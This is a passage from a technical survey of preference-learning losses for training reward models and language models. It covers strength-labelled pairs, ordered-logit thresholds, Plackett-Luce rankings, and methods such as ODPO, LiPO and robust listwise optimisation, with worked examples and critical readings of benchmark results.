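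Suppose that annotators compare the three responses A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and always call A slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and A better than C. With targets of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.85, the ideal gaps would be 1.10, 1.10 and 1.73. No set of rewards can match all three, because the gaps from A to B and from B to C must add up to the gap from A to C. The total loss is lowest when the middle response, B, is 0.97 below A and 0.97 above C, which is very close to the true gaps of 1. The margin and weighted losses have no minimum for these labels because, like the plain loss, they keep falling as the gaps grow.

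When annotators disagree, the weighted loss has a minimum, but the weights can move it. For example, if 88% of annotators call A much better than C (weight 3) and 12% call C slightly better (weight 1), the loss is lowest at a gap of 3.1 between A and C, instead of 2 without the weights.

For Llama 3, Meta's team kept only pairs from the top two strength levels and treated those levels as one, so a margin based on strength would have been the same for every pair.

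### Ratings, preferences and three losses on the same data

HelpSteer2-Preference allows a fair comparison of these losses because it has ratings and strength labels for the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories, and a model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher. Some models started from the chat model, and others from a reward model already trained to predict the helpfulness ratings.

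| Loss | From the chat model | From the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin did not help models that started from the chat model, whereas the weight added 1.2 points. Much of that gain came from the Chat-Hard category, which compares good responses with great ones. On this category, the weighted loss scored 83.5, the plain loss 80.3 and the margin loss 78.5. Extra weight on the clearest pairs improved accuracy on close ones, which is a little surprising, but these are single scores that differ by only a few points.

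The ratings model alone scored 93.0, about the same as the best model trained only on preferences. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotations. The two formats overlap heavily, since the strength labels correlate at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. Still, training on both worked better than training on either alone. Turning rating differences into preference pairs gave disappointing results in the team's early experiments. They suspect that annotators approach the task differently when they rate responses one at a time.

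With DPO, the choice of loss made no measurable difference. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of nearly three points either way. Reinforcement learning with the team's best reward model, trained on both formats, reached 85.0.

### ODPO's results

Amini and colleagues justify the offset by assuming that a judge perceives each response's reward with random noise of the kind that produces the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then maximises σ(d − Δ), the probability that the chosen response's perceived reward exceeds the rejected response's by more than Δ.

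They take the logarithm of the score difference because it kept the model closer to its starting point. The logarithm also makes the offset negative for differences below one. In their test on movie reviews, where scores run from 0 to 2, a pair that differs by 0.1 gets an offset of −2.3. At a gap of zero, this offset reduces the push from 0.50 to 0.09, so near ties have little effect on training.

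The clearest gains came from tasks with automatic scores. Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large to write positive reviews, scored by a sentiment classifier, and varied how strongly training penalised drift from the starting model. They then looked for the best trade-offs between sentiment and drift, meaning models that no other model beat on both. ODPO produced all of these models with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and two thirds of them with 7,500. In a second task, ODPO cut the toxicity of another model's output by almost half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO.

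The evidence from human scores is much weaker. For summaries of Reddit posts, Amini and colleagues derived the offsets from people's ratings on a seven-point scale. They sampled summaries at five temperatures (higher temperatures make the output more random) and used GPT-4 to compare ODPO's summaries with DPO's. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. With 100 test prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about five points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

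### Learned thresholds

Someone has to choose the numbers for margins, weights and soft targets, and none of these methods models how annotators pick a label. For example, offsets of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "significantly better" do not model that choice, because a response that wins by more than 3 also wins by more than 1 and so fits both labels.

Afsharrad and colleagues use the ordered-logit model instead, which adds more thresholds to Rao and Kupper's tie model. The thresholds divide the gap that an annotator perceives into intervals, one for each label, and the HelpSteer scale needs three thresholds on each side of zero. If the positive ones are ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃, the probabilities of the three labels that favour the first response are

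P(slightly better) = σ(ζ₂ − d) − σ(ζ₁ − d),

P(better) = σ(ζ₃ − d) − σ(ζ₂ − d),

P(much better) = 1 − σ(ζ₃ − d) = σ(d − ζ₃).

"No difference" corresponds to the interval around zero, and the labels that favour the second response correspond to the intervals below it. The seven probabilities sum to one. The loss is the negative log probability of the observed label, and training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model.

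To find the push, take a label whose interval runs from a to b. Its probability is σ(b − d) − σ(a − d). Since the derivative of σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), differentiating the logarithm of this probability and cancelling the common factor leaves

σ(a − d) − σ(d − b).

The first term raises a gap that is too small for the label, and the second lowers one that is too large. The two terms balance when the gap is halfway between the thresholds. The label "much better" has no upper threshold, so the second term disappears and the loss is the Llama 2 margin loss with ζ₃ as a learned margin.

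Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the gap is 2. The push is then 0.73 for a "much better" pair, the same as with a fixed margin of 3. For a "slightly better" pair it is −0.44, which is in the same direction as the soft target's push but stronger.

### Why the thresholds need a penalty

If every gap in the training data already lies in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number lowers the loss. A "slightly better" pair with a gap of 1 and thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 has a loss of 1.41. Doubling everything reduces this to 0.77, and multiplying by ten reduces it to 0.01. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that in this situation the loss has no finite minimum. A large network that can fit all its training labels may therefore inflate its rewards indefinitely. (The plain Bradley-Terry loss has the same weakness if the model orders every training pair correctly.)

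They add a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. This also restrains the rewards, which have to fit between the thresholds. In their runs, values of λ from 0.1 to 5 worked best, and lower values made training unstable. To keep the thresholds in order, they learn the distance from each threshold to the next as an exponential, which is always positive.

The symmetric form sets each negative threshold to minus its positive counterpart, so the model learns three thresholds instead of six. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two responses reverses the label. They suggest that an asymmetric form could capture biases such as loss aversion. But the sign of a HelpSteer label only records whether the better response appeared first or second, so the extra thresholds can mainly capture a bias towards one position. That bias is small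 in HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The symmetric form scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons described below.

### How the ordered-logit model performed

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. They tested the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the symmetric ordered-logit model and the three simpler losses, with the highest of the four in bold.

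| Benchmark and training data | Model | Margin | Weight | Soft target | Ordered-logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | **65.7** | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 |
| | Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | **64.7** |
| | Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | **63.7** |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | **67.6** |
| | Mistral | **62.0** | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| | Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | **61.5** |
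| RewardBench, HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
| | Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| | Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |

The ordered-logit model scores highest in seven of the twelve rows, the margin and the weight in two each, and the soft target in one. The ordered-logit model averages 71.1 over all rows, compared with 69.4 for the weight, 69.1 for the margin and 66.8 for the soft target. It is the best single choice here, but on average it scores only 0.2 points higher than the best simpler loss for each row.

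Each result comes from one training run, and other runs in the same study suggest that chance affects the scores a good deal. To test robustness, Afsharrad and colleagues moved a share of the training labels one level up or down at random. Moving 75% of them lowered the Llama model's RewardBench score from 84.3 to 80.8, but moving all of them gave 84.6. More corruption is unlikely to help, so differences of three or four points may well be noise. Moving a label one level also never reverses the winner, since "slightly better" becomes "no difference" at worst. Replacing half the labels with random ones, which often does reverse the winner, lowered the score to 75.7.

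These comparisons also leave out the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they don't show whether strength labels help at all. Afsharrad and colleagues compare that loss with the ordered-logit model in one case, Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The plain model misordered 433 RewardBench pairs, and the ordered-logit model misordered 282, or 35% fewer.

### Two headline figures

In the same comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues measured the severity of errors by how far the rejected response's reward exceeded the chosen one's in each wrongly ordered pair. They report an average of 3.83 for the plain model and 0.50 for the ordered-logit model, a fall of 87%.

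These are raw reward gaps, and the study describes no step that puts the two models on the same scale. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by 0.13 would cut its average error margin by 87% without changing how it ranks any pair. The threshold penalty keeps the ordered-logit model's rewards small. In runs on HelpSteer3, its rewards for unseen responses settled between about −2 and 2, but without the penalty they kept growing. The plain loss does not limit the size of rewards in this way. Rewards from Wang and colleagues' best model, for example, ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

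The claim probably has some merit. If we read the gaps as Bradley-Terry predictions, an error of 3.83 means 98% confidence in the wrong response, so the plain model is badly overconfident on those pairs. But a developer could reduce that overconfidence without strength labels by dividing the model's rewards by a constant after training. A fairer comparison would divide each model's error margins by its typical gap on correctly ordered pairs. The 35% fall in the number of errors doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so it is better evidence.

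The other figure measures how well the model predicts the strength label itself. Afsharrad and colleagues say in their introduction that the model comes within one level of the true label about 85% of the time on held-out data. That result is from the HelpSteer3 validation data, where the model predicted the exact label about 55% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, it was within one level 72.5% of the time and exactly right 29.7% of the time. On its HelpSteer2 training data, it reached 95.7% and 60.2%, so much of the fine detail it learned did not generalise.

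In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs average out to no difference and another 33% to "slightly better" in one direction or the other, so always predicting "no difference" would be within one level about 55% of the time. The ordered-logit model clearly beats this baseline, though by less than the headline figure suggests.

Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the margin, weighted and soft-target losses. Those models came within one level of the correct label for only 37% to 49% of test pairs, which is worse than the constant guess. This is probably because the thresholds were fitted to gaps on the training pairs, where the reward models had already learned the answers. Fitting them to unseen pairs would better test whether thresholds have to be learned during training.

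### Asking which of two preferences is stronger

Annotators may understand "slightly better" differently even when they agree on the winner. Chittepu and colleagues therefore propose asking which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference, which requires no scale. The pairs can have different prompts. If A is judged to beat B by more than C beats D, the gap between C and D becomes the minimum margin between A and B.

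In their version for DPO, called DPO-PoP (for "preference over preference"), the loss is

−log σ(d_strong − d_weak),

where both gaps use implicit rewards. Training treats d_weak as a fixed number. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. To keep training stable, Chittepu and colleagues also limit this margin to between 0 and 10 and compute it from a slowly changing copy of the model.

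They had no human answers to this question, so they derived the labels from UltraFeedback scores in most experiments and used GPT-4.1-mini in one. They also tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. Random sampling pairs preferences at random, so strong preferences are more often the ones whose responses training pushes apart. Iterative sampling matches each preference with weaker ones so that all preferences have that role equally often.

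The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B with labels from UltraFeedback scores. Accuracy is the share of test pairs ordered correctly. The win rate is against ordinary DPO, as judged by the reward model UltraRM.

| Method | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | – |
| DPO, score difference as margin | 71.9 | 61.3 |
| DPO, score difference as weight | 72.1 | 53.7 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 80.0 | 57.8 |
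| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 71.1 | 62.4 |

Iterative sampling made the model much better at ordering pairs, mostly those with a small difference, but random sampling produced better responses. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that iterative sampling overfits to weak, noisy preferences. If so, focusing on near ties can make a model better at judging responses but worse at writing them.

Random sampling does about as well as a margin taken directly from the scores. Its advantage is larger with labels from GPT-4.1-mini and only 5,000 preferences, at 62.2% against 56.9%. UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it may favour methods that fit that dataset's scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark that adjusts for length, the same two models scored 11.1 and 10.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

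In a robustness test, Chittepu and colleagues flipped labels at random, more often when the two preferences were close in strength. At the highest noise setting, a label for two preferences that differed by two points was correct only 53% of the time. Random sampling still won 59% of comparisons with DPO, slightly more than the 56% at the lowest noise setting. This suggests that part of the gain comes from varying the margin at all, whether or not the labels correctly identify the stronger preference.

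Annotators would also have to read more with this method, because each question requires comparing four responses. Studies still need to test whether people answer such questions more consistently than they use a strength scale in this setting.

### Margins that vary with the prompt

A fixed margin treats "slightly better" as the same distance for every prompt. But preferences may be much noisier for a vague request than for a sum with one right answer. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a scale q for each prompt. Their method, UNM-DPO, has two versions, which put the following expressions inside −log σ(·):

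d/q − m in the "advantage-only" version, and

(d − m)/q in the "whole-residual" version.

With a margin of 1 and a scale of 2, the advantage-only expression becomes positive only when the gap exceeds 2. In the whole-residual version, the threshold stays at 1, but the expression changes more slowly as the gap moves above or below it.

Estimating q is hard because most prompts have only one pair, and even several pairs may not be enough. Suppose the labels for A over B, B over C and A over C have margins of 1, 1 and 2. Because the first two margins add up to the third, the model can fit them equally well with a different scale by shifting the rewards of the three responses. If the third margin were 3, no such shift would work. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the comparison scores determine the scale only when the margins can't be written as differences between fixed numbers, one for each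 response.

Khorasani and colleagues estimate the scale from what prompts have in common. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. Each model computes reward gaps for the prompts in the group it was not trained on. A small network learns from these gaps and the strength labels to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt. This network stays fixed while the final model trains. They do not call the predicted scale a measure of annotator noise, since it may also reflect difficult prompts or mistakes by the auxiliary models.

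The method was tested on HelpSteer3 with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. On 800 prompts, a Skywork reward model compared the responses with those from ordinary DPO. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±3.4 points.

| Method | Win rate, 1B | Win rate, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 50.6 | 54.8 |
| ODPO | 51.4 | 52.8 |
| MMPO | 49.1 | 45.8 |
| UNM-DPO, advantage-only | 56.9 | 53.3 |
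| UNM-DPO, whole-residual | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Whole-residual, normalised for length | 61.5 | 65.3 |

The last row divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens (words or parts of words), so that long responses don't get large implicit rewards just for being long. On the 8B model, this version won 56.6% with q fixed at 1, so most of its lead over DPO depends on the learned scale. On AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.1, it scored 21.6 with the learned scale and 17.8 with the fixed scale, compared with 16.4 for DPO.

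These results are promising, but they come from one training run per method, and Khorasani and colleagues did not fully retune the competing methods. Training with the five auxiliary models also takes considerably more compute. The table shows little benefit from using strength labels in simpler ways. A fixed margin had no clear effect on the 1B model and helped the 8B model modestly, while MMPO's soft targets did worse than ordinary DPO on the 8B model. SimPO, which normalises for length but ignores strength labels, won 58.9% on the 8B model, more than any method in the table except the length-normalised one.

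## Full rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

A strength label grades one pair of responses, while a ranking orders several responses to the same prompt, so a middle response is placed below some and above others. Ranking K responses also gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, and the annotator reads the prompt only once. The usual model for such data is the Plackett-Luce model, which the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced independently.

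### Picking the best remaining response

The model assumes that annotators build a ranking from the top. They pick the best response on the list, set it aside, pick the best of the rest, and continue until one response is left. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The probability of the ranking y₁, y₂, …, y_K, from best to worst, is therefore a product with one factor for each stage k:

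P(y₁, …, y_K) = ∏ₖ exp(r(x, yₖ)) / [exp(r(x, yₖ)) + exp(r(x, yₖ₊₁)) + … + exp(r(x, y_K))].

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

If responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the annotator picks A in the first stage with probability 67%, B with 24% and C with 9%. If A goes first, B beats C in the second stage with probability 73%. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. Calculating the other orders in the same way and adding them up shows that B comes second in 51% of rankings, first in 24% and last in 24%. A ranks above B in 73% of them, exactly as often as in a direct comparison under Bradley-Terry.

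Rafailov and colleagues also derived a DPO version, though they did not test it. As with pairs, the term β log Z(x) cancels, this time at every stage. Writing sₖ for the implicit reward of the response in place k, the loss is

−Σₖ log { exp(sₖ) / [exp(sₖ) + exp(sₖ₊₁) + … + exp(s_K)] }.

Training on only the pair of A and C left the probability of B undetermined. With full rankings, every stage that includes B constrains that probability. Given enough rankings from annotators who follow the model, the loss is lowest when the gaps from A to B and from B to C are both 1.

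### Which way training moves the middle response

Suppose all three responses start with equal rewards and an annotator ranks them A, B, C. The table shows the gradient of three losses with respect to each reward. A negative gradient means training raises the reward. The first row gives the average gradient under the rule used for Zephyr, which pairs the top response with a random other one.

| Loss | A | B | C |
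|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, A against B or C | −1/2 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| Sum over all three pairs | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Plackett-Luce | −2/3 | −1/6 | +5/6 |

Using the single pair lowers B as much as it lowers C. Using all pairs leaves B unchanged, because B loses to A and beats C, and the two results cancel.

Plackett-Luce raises B slightly. In the first stage, each response has a one-third chance of coming first. A wins, so its gradient is −2/3, while B and C each get +1/3. In the second stage, B beats C, which adds −1/2 to B's gradient and +1/2 to C's. B's total is −1/6 because losing to A adds only 1/3 in a three-way contest, compared with 1/2 in a direct match, and this is outweighed by the −1/2 from beating C.

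This upward push comes from the assumption that people rank from the top. A model in which annotators repeatedly pick the worst remaining response would lower B, because the same ranking would give A, B and C gradients of −5/6, +1/6 and +2/3. The push also fades during training, and once the model has learned the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, another ranking of A, B, C gives B a gradient of only −0.02.

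For four responses with equal starting scores, the Plackett-Luce loss has gradients of −0.75, −0.42, +0.08 and +1.08, from best to worst. The second-best response is pushed up more than half as strongly as the best, and the third's score barely changes. Summing the pairwise loss over all six pairs gives −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5, so the second is pushed up only a third as strongly as the best. Either loss treats a close second, like Q in the UltraFeedback example, more favorably than a single pair that can only label it "rejected".

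### Near-duplicates on the list

Under Plackett-Luce, the odds of picking A over B are the same whatever else is on the list. This property is called independence from irrelevant alternatives. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2021) notes that it is sometimes too strong an assumption for real data.

The Plackett-Luce model can predict rankings poorly when some responses are near-duplicates. Suppose half of all annotators prefer a warm letter to a list of practical steps, and half prefer the list, so the two responses deserve equal rewards. If we add a second letter that differs from the first only by a comma, annotators who like letters rank both above the list, the others rank both below it, and everyone orders the two letters at random. The list never comes second, but Plackett-Luce with equal rewards for all three responses predicts that it will a third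 of the time.

Fitting Plackett-Luce to these rankings puts the list of steps 0.25 below the letters, as if it lost 56% of comparisons with either one. With three near-identical letters, the gap grows to 0.42. The gap appears because the list of steps wins only one stage when it comes first but loses two or three when it comes last. Splitting the rankings into pairs avoids the error, because the list of steps then wins and loses equally often, so the fitted gap is zero. The error matters in practice because developers often sample all the responses to a prompt from the same model, so several may be close variants of one answer.

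A related problem affects polarising responses. In *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, Nagpal (2025) shows that the Plackett-Luce formula matches the one used to fit the Cox model, which medical statisticians use to study survival times. The Cox model assumes that the ratio between two patients' risks stays constant over time. For responses, the equivalent assumption implies that the better of two is more likely to meet any standard of quality, low or high. A response that half the annotators rate 5 and half rate 1 violates this when compared with one that everybody rates 3, because it is more likely to reach a 4 but less likely to reach a 2. Nagpal concludes that Plackett-Luce will probably misjudge preferences on polarising subjects.

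### Careless lower ranks

The Plackett-Luce loss also weights every stage equally. An annotator may choose the top response carefully and order the rest arbitrarily, but the loss still treats the lower places as real preferences.

Random ordering of the lower ranks mainly distorts the reward of the middle response. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and annotators pick the best response with the correct probabilities but order the other two by tossing a coin. With many such rankings, the fitted rewards are 1.14, 0.21 and 0. A's lead over B is nearly right at 0.93, but B's lead over C shrinks from 1 to 0.21, so B looks almost as bad as C. Splitting the rankings into pairs helps only a little, giving 1.27, 0.34 and 0.

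A developer who knows that annotators ordered the lower ranks carelessly can keep only the first stage of the loss, which recovers the correct gaps. But if the annotators were careful throughout, this makes the estimated rewards less precise. For three equally good responses, dropping the second stage raises their variance by 75%. It would therefore help to ask annotators how far down the list they were sure of their order.

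### Rankings with tied tiers

Many rankings are incomplete. For example, four responses with scores of 5, 5, 3 and 2 form three tiers, but the scores don't determine the order of the two responses in the top tier.

The exact solution is to add up the probabilities of all full rankings that fit the tiers. If A and B share the top tier and C is below them, the rankings A > B > C and B > A > C both fit. Their probabilities are 0.49 and 0.22, so the tiered ranking has a probability of about 0.70. The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum.

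When A, B and C start equal, B's gradient depends on its tier: −5/12 if B shares the top tier with A, −1/6 if B ranks between A and C, and +1/3 if B shares the bottom tier with C. The choice of tier therefore affects training on a middle response, even though in all three cases A is never below B and C is never above it.

A shared tier means only that the order is unknown, so it suits data from annotators who stopped ranking early. If A and B both score far above C, the loss is close to zero however large the gap between A and B. The tie losses of Rao-Kupper and Davidson penalise a large gap between tied responses, so they suit data from annotators who judged the responses equal.

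The number of orders in a tier grows very fast. A tier of 20 items has more than 10¹⁸ possible orders. Ma and colleagues avoid listing them by using another description of the Plackett-Luce model, in which each item's reward gets independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution and the items are sorted by the total. One tier then ranks above all the lower ones if its lowest total exceeds their highest total. The probability of this is a single integral,

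∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − u^(w/W)) du,

where the product runs over the items in the upper tier, w is the exponential of each item's reward, and W is the sum of these exponentials over all lower items. For A and B above C, W is 1 and the two values of w are 7.39 and 2.72. The integral is 1 − 1/8.39 − 1/3.72 + 1/11.11, which again gives 0.70.

With this method, computation grows with the cube of the tier size instead of its factorial. Ma and colleagues needed this for tagging documents, where the relevant labels form one tier and up to millions of irrelevant labels form another. A list of four responses requires adding up at most six orders, so a developer can do the sum directly.

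### Splitting a ranking into pairs

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-known use of rankings in language-model training, but it did not use Plackett-Luce. Annotators ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs, a practice called rank-breaking. This gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

These pairs overlap heavily, since each of nine responses appears in eight of them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they processed all pairs from a prompt together. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs also keeps prompts with longer lists, which produce more pairs, from dominating training.

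Rank-breaking treats the pairs as independent, but pairs from a full ranking are not. If A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied how much this matters in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assuming that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Under these assumptions, estimates from the full Plackett-Luce likelihood and from the split pairs both converge to the true reward as the data grow, but the full-likelihood estimate has lower variance.

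In simulations with lists of 4 and 9 items, the full likelihood had smaller errors, and its advantage was larger for the longer lists. The theory is less clear for small datasets, because the error bound Zhu and colleagues prove for the full likelihood grows with list length, while their bound for split pairs does not. They think this reflects a loose proof.

When all the responses are equally good, using the full likelihood instead of split pairs reduces the variance of the estimated rewards by 4% for lists of three, 6% for lists of four and 12% for lists of nine. A developer with lists of four could therefore get the same precision from about 6% fewer rankings. This gain is small, and the full model, unlike split pairs, goes wrong when the list contains near-duplicates. Developers can't increase the gain much by asking for longer lists, because people struggle to compare many items. Zhu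 and colleagues cite a recommendation of at most seven.

### PRO

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, were among the first to train a language model directly on whole rankings. Their method, PRO, contrasts the best response with all the others, then the second-best with those below it, and so on, which gives the Plackett-Luce loss. PRO scores each response by its average log-probability per token, without comparing it to a starting model as DPO's implicit reward does. It also has a loss that trains the model to imitate the top response.

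In one version of PRO, a reward model's scores control how strongly the loss separates two responses. Each log-probability is divided by a temperature, which is one over the difference between the two scores. As the scores get closer, the temperature rises and the loss pushes the lower-scored response down less. Song and colleagues found that this helped a lot when they left out the imitation loss and a little when they kept it.

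They trained LLaMA-7B on a dialogue dataset with two responses per prompt, then added a third response from another model and ranked all three with a reward model. A different reward model scored the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| Three, one from Alpaca | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Three, one from ChatGPT | 64.10 | 67.97 |

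With two responses, the Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry formulas are the same, so PRO's lead in the first row must come from other differences between the methods, such as the imitation loss. With three responses, PRO is ahead in one case and slightly behind in the other. Adding a response from ChatGPT mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PRO, raising DPO's score by 11 points and PRO's by 13.

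### LiPO and weights that depend on rank

Search engines face a similar problem when they sort documents by relevance, and researchers in that field have compared ranking losses for decades. In early 2024, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, brought several of these losses to language models. Their preferred version, LiPO-λ, uses DPO's loss on every pair in the list but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight from LambdaRank, a method for ranking search results. For responses i and j, the weight is

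|Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ)|.

G is 2^ψ − 1, where ψ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and τ is the response's current rank according to the model being trained. The first factor is large when the labels differ a lot, and the second when one of the responses is near the top of the model's ranking. Together they measure how much a standard score for search results would change if the two responses swapped places.

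The first factor accounts for how far apart the labels are, which the order alone doesn't show. Liu, Qin and colleagues compare two lists, one with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Plackett-Luce treats them identically because their order is the same, but LiPO-λ gives the first list weights roughly 40 to 60 times as large.

LiPO-λ can raise or lower a middle response's reward, depending on how the model currently ranks the responses. If each label is the response's average chance of winning, counting a comparison with itself as a half, the labels for A, B and C are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. When the model already ranks them correctly, the weights (using base-2 logarithms) are 0.08 for A and B, 0.02 for B and C, and 0.20 for A and C. While the rewards are nearly equal, B's loss to A therefore outweighs its win over C, and training lowers B's reward.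 If the model ranks them in reverse order, the weights for the first two pairs become 0.03 and 0.07, and training raises B's reward.

Liu, Qin and colleagues tested these losses on T5 models, which are small and old by current standards. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a model with 770 million parameters and labeled them by comparing every pair with a larger reward model. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat the reference responses according to another language model, PaLM 2. The 95% confidence intervals are about one percentage point either way.

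| Loss | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the list | 58.6 | 28.9 |
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 |

Plackett-Luce did no better than DPO applied to all pairs. Losses that fit each response's label separately, without comparing responses, did much worse than both. LiPO-λ did slightly better than Plackett-Luce and DPO, and human raters also preferred it. Shown one response each from LiPO-λ, DPO and Plackett-Luce, they chose LiPO-λ's as the best summary in 40% of cases, DPO's in 19% and Plackett-Luce's in 16%. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%.

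The team also varied list length. Most losses, including ordinary DPO, improved when lists grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists got longer.

These gains come mainly from lists labelled by a reward model. The one test on human rankings used about 2,600 prompts with three responses each. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons, DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. With 155 test prompts, the sampling error is over three points, so this test can't show which method is better.

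Later methods took up both ideas. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) directly optimises a ranking score used in search and reports better results than earlier pairwise and listwise losses, again with a reward model as the judge. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026), which covers image generators, uses the reward scores instead of the order. It converts the scores of all images for a prompt into shares that add up to one, then subtracts the average share from each. The target for an image's implicit reward has the same sign as the result. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and a temperature of 1, B's share is 24%. This is below the average of a third, so B gets a negative target although its reward is halfway between those of A and C.

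### Training on rankings that may be wrong

A ranking gives a judge more chances to make a mistake than a single pair does. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, therefore change the Plackett-Luce loss to allow for errors. They assume that the observed ranking may be wrong with a probability of up to ρ, and train against the worst case. The loss becomes

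(1 − ρ) × (loss for the observed ranking) + ρ × (loss for the worst ranking).

The worst ranking is the one with the highest loss. Wu and colleagues prove that it always orders the responses from lowest implicit reward to highest, the reverse of the model's current order, so there is no need to check every possible order. With two responses that the model already orders correctly, the result is the soft-target loss with a target of 1 − ρ. With three, B is second in both the observed ranking and its reverse, so at nearly equal rewards the change weakens the pushes on A and C but leaves the push on B unchanged.

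The team trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses after corrupting the training rankings in two ways. The first swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, and the second moved a lower-ranked response to the top. They measured how well the models ranked new responses using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model when every training ranking was corrupted. The robust version uses ρ = 0.05.

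| Training rankings | DPO on pairs | Plackett-Luce | Robust Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest pair swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response on top | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Swapping the closest pair in every list reduced the share of pairs that Plackett-Luce ordered correctly from 68% to 66%, while putting the wrong response on top reduced it to 55%. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the early stages of the ranking, which dominate the likelihood. A judge who confuses two close middle responses therefore does little damage as long as the top choice is right.

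The robust loss helped most with the severe errors, but it is sensitive to ρ. With ρ set to 0.10, it scored 0.076 on the same data, lower than ordinary Plackett-Luce. The advantage of full rankings over pairs also depended on the model. On clean data, a 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 0.298 with DPO and 0.288 with Plackett-Luce.

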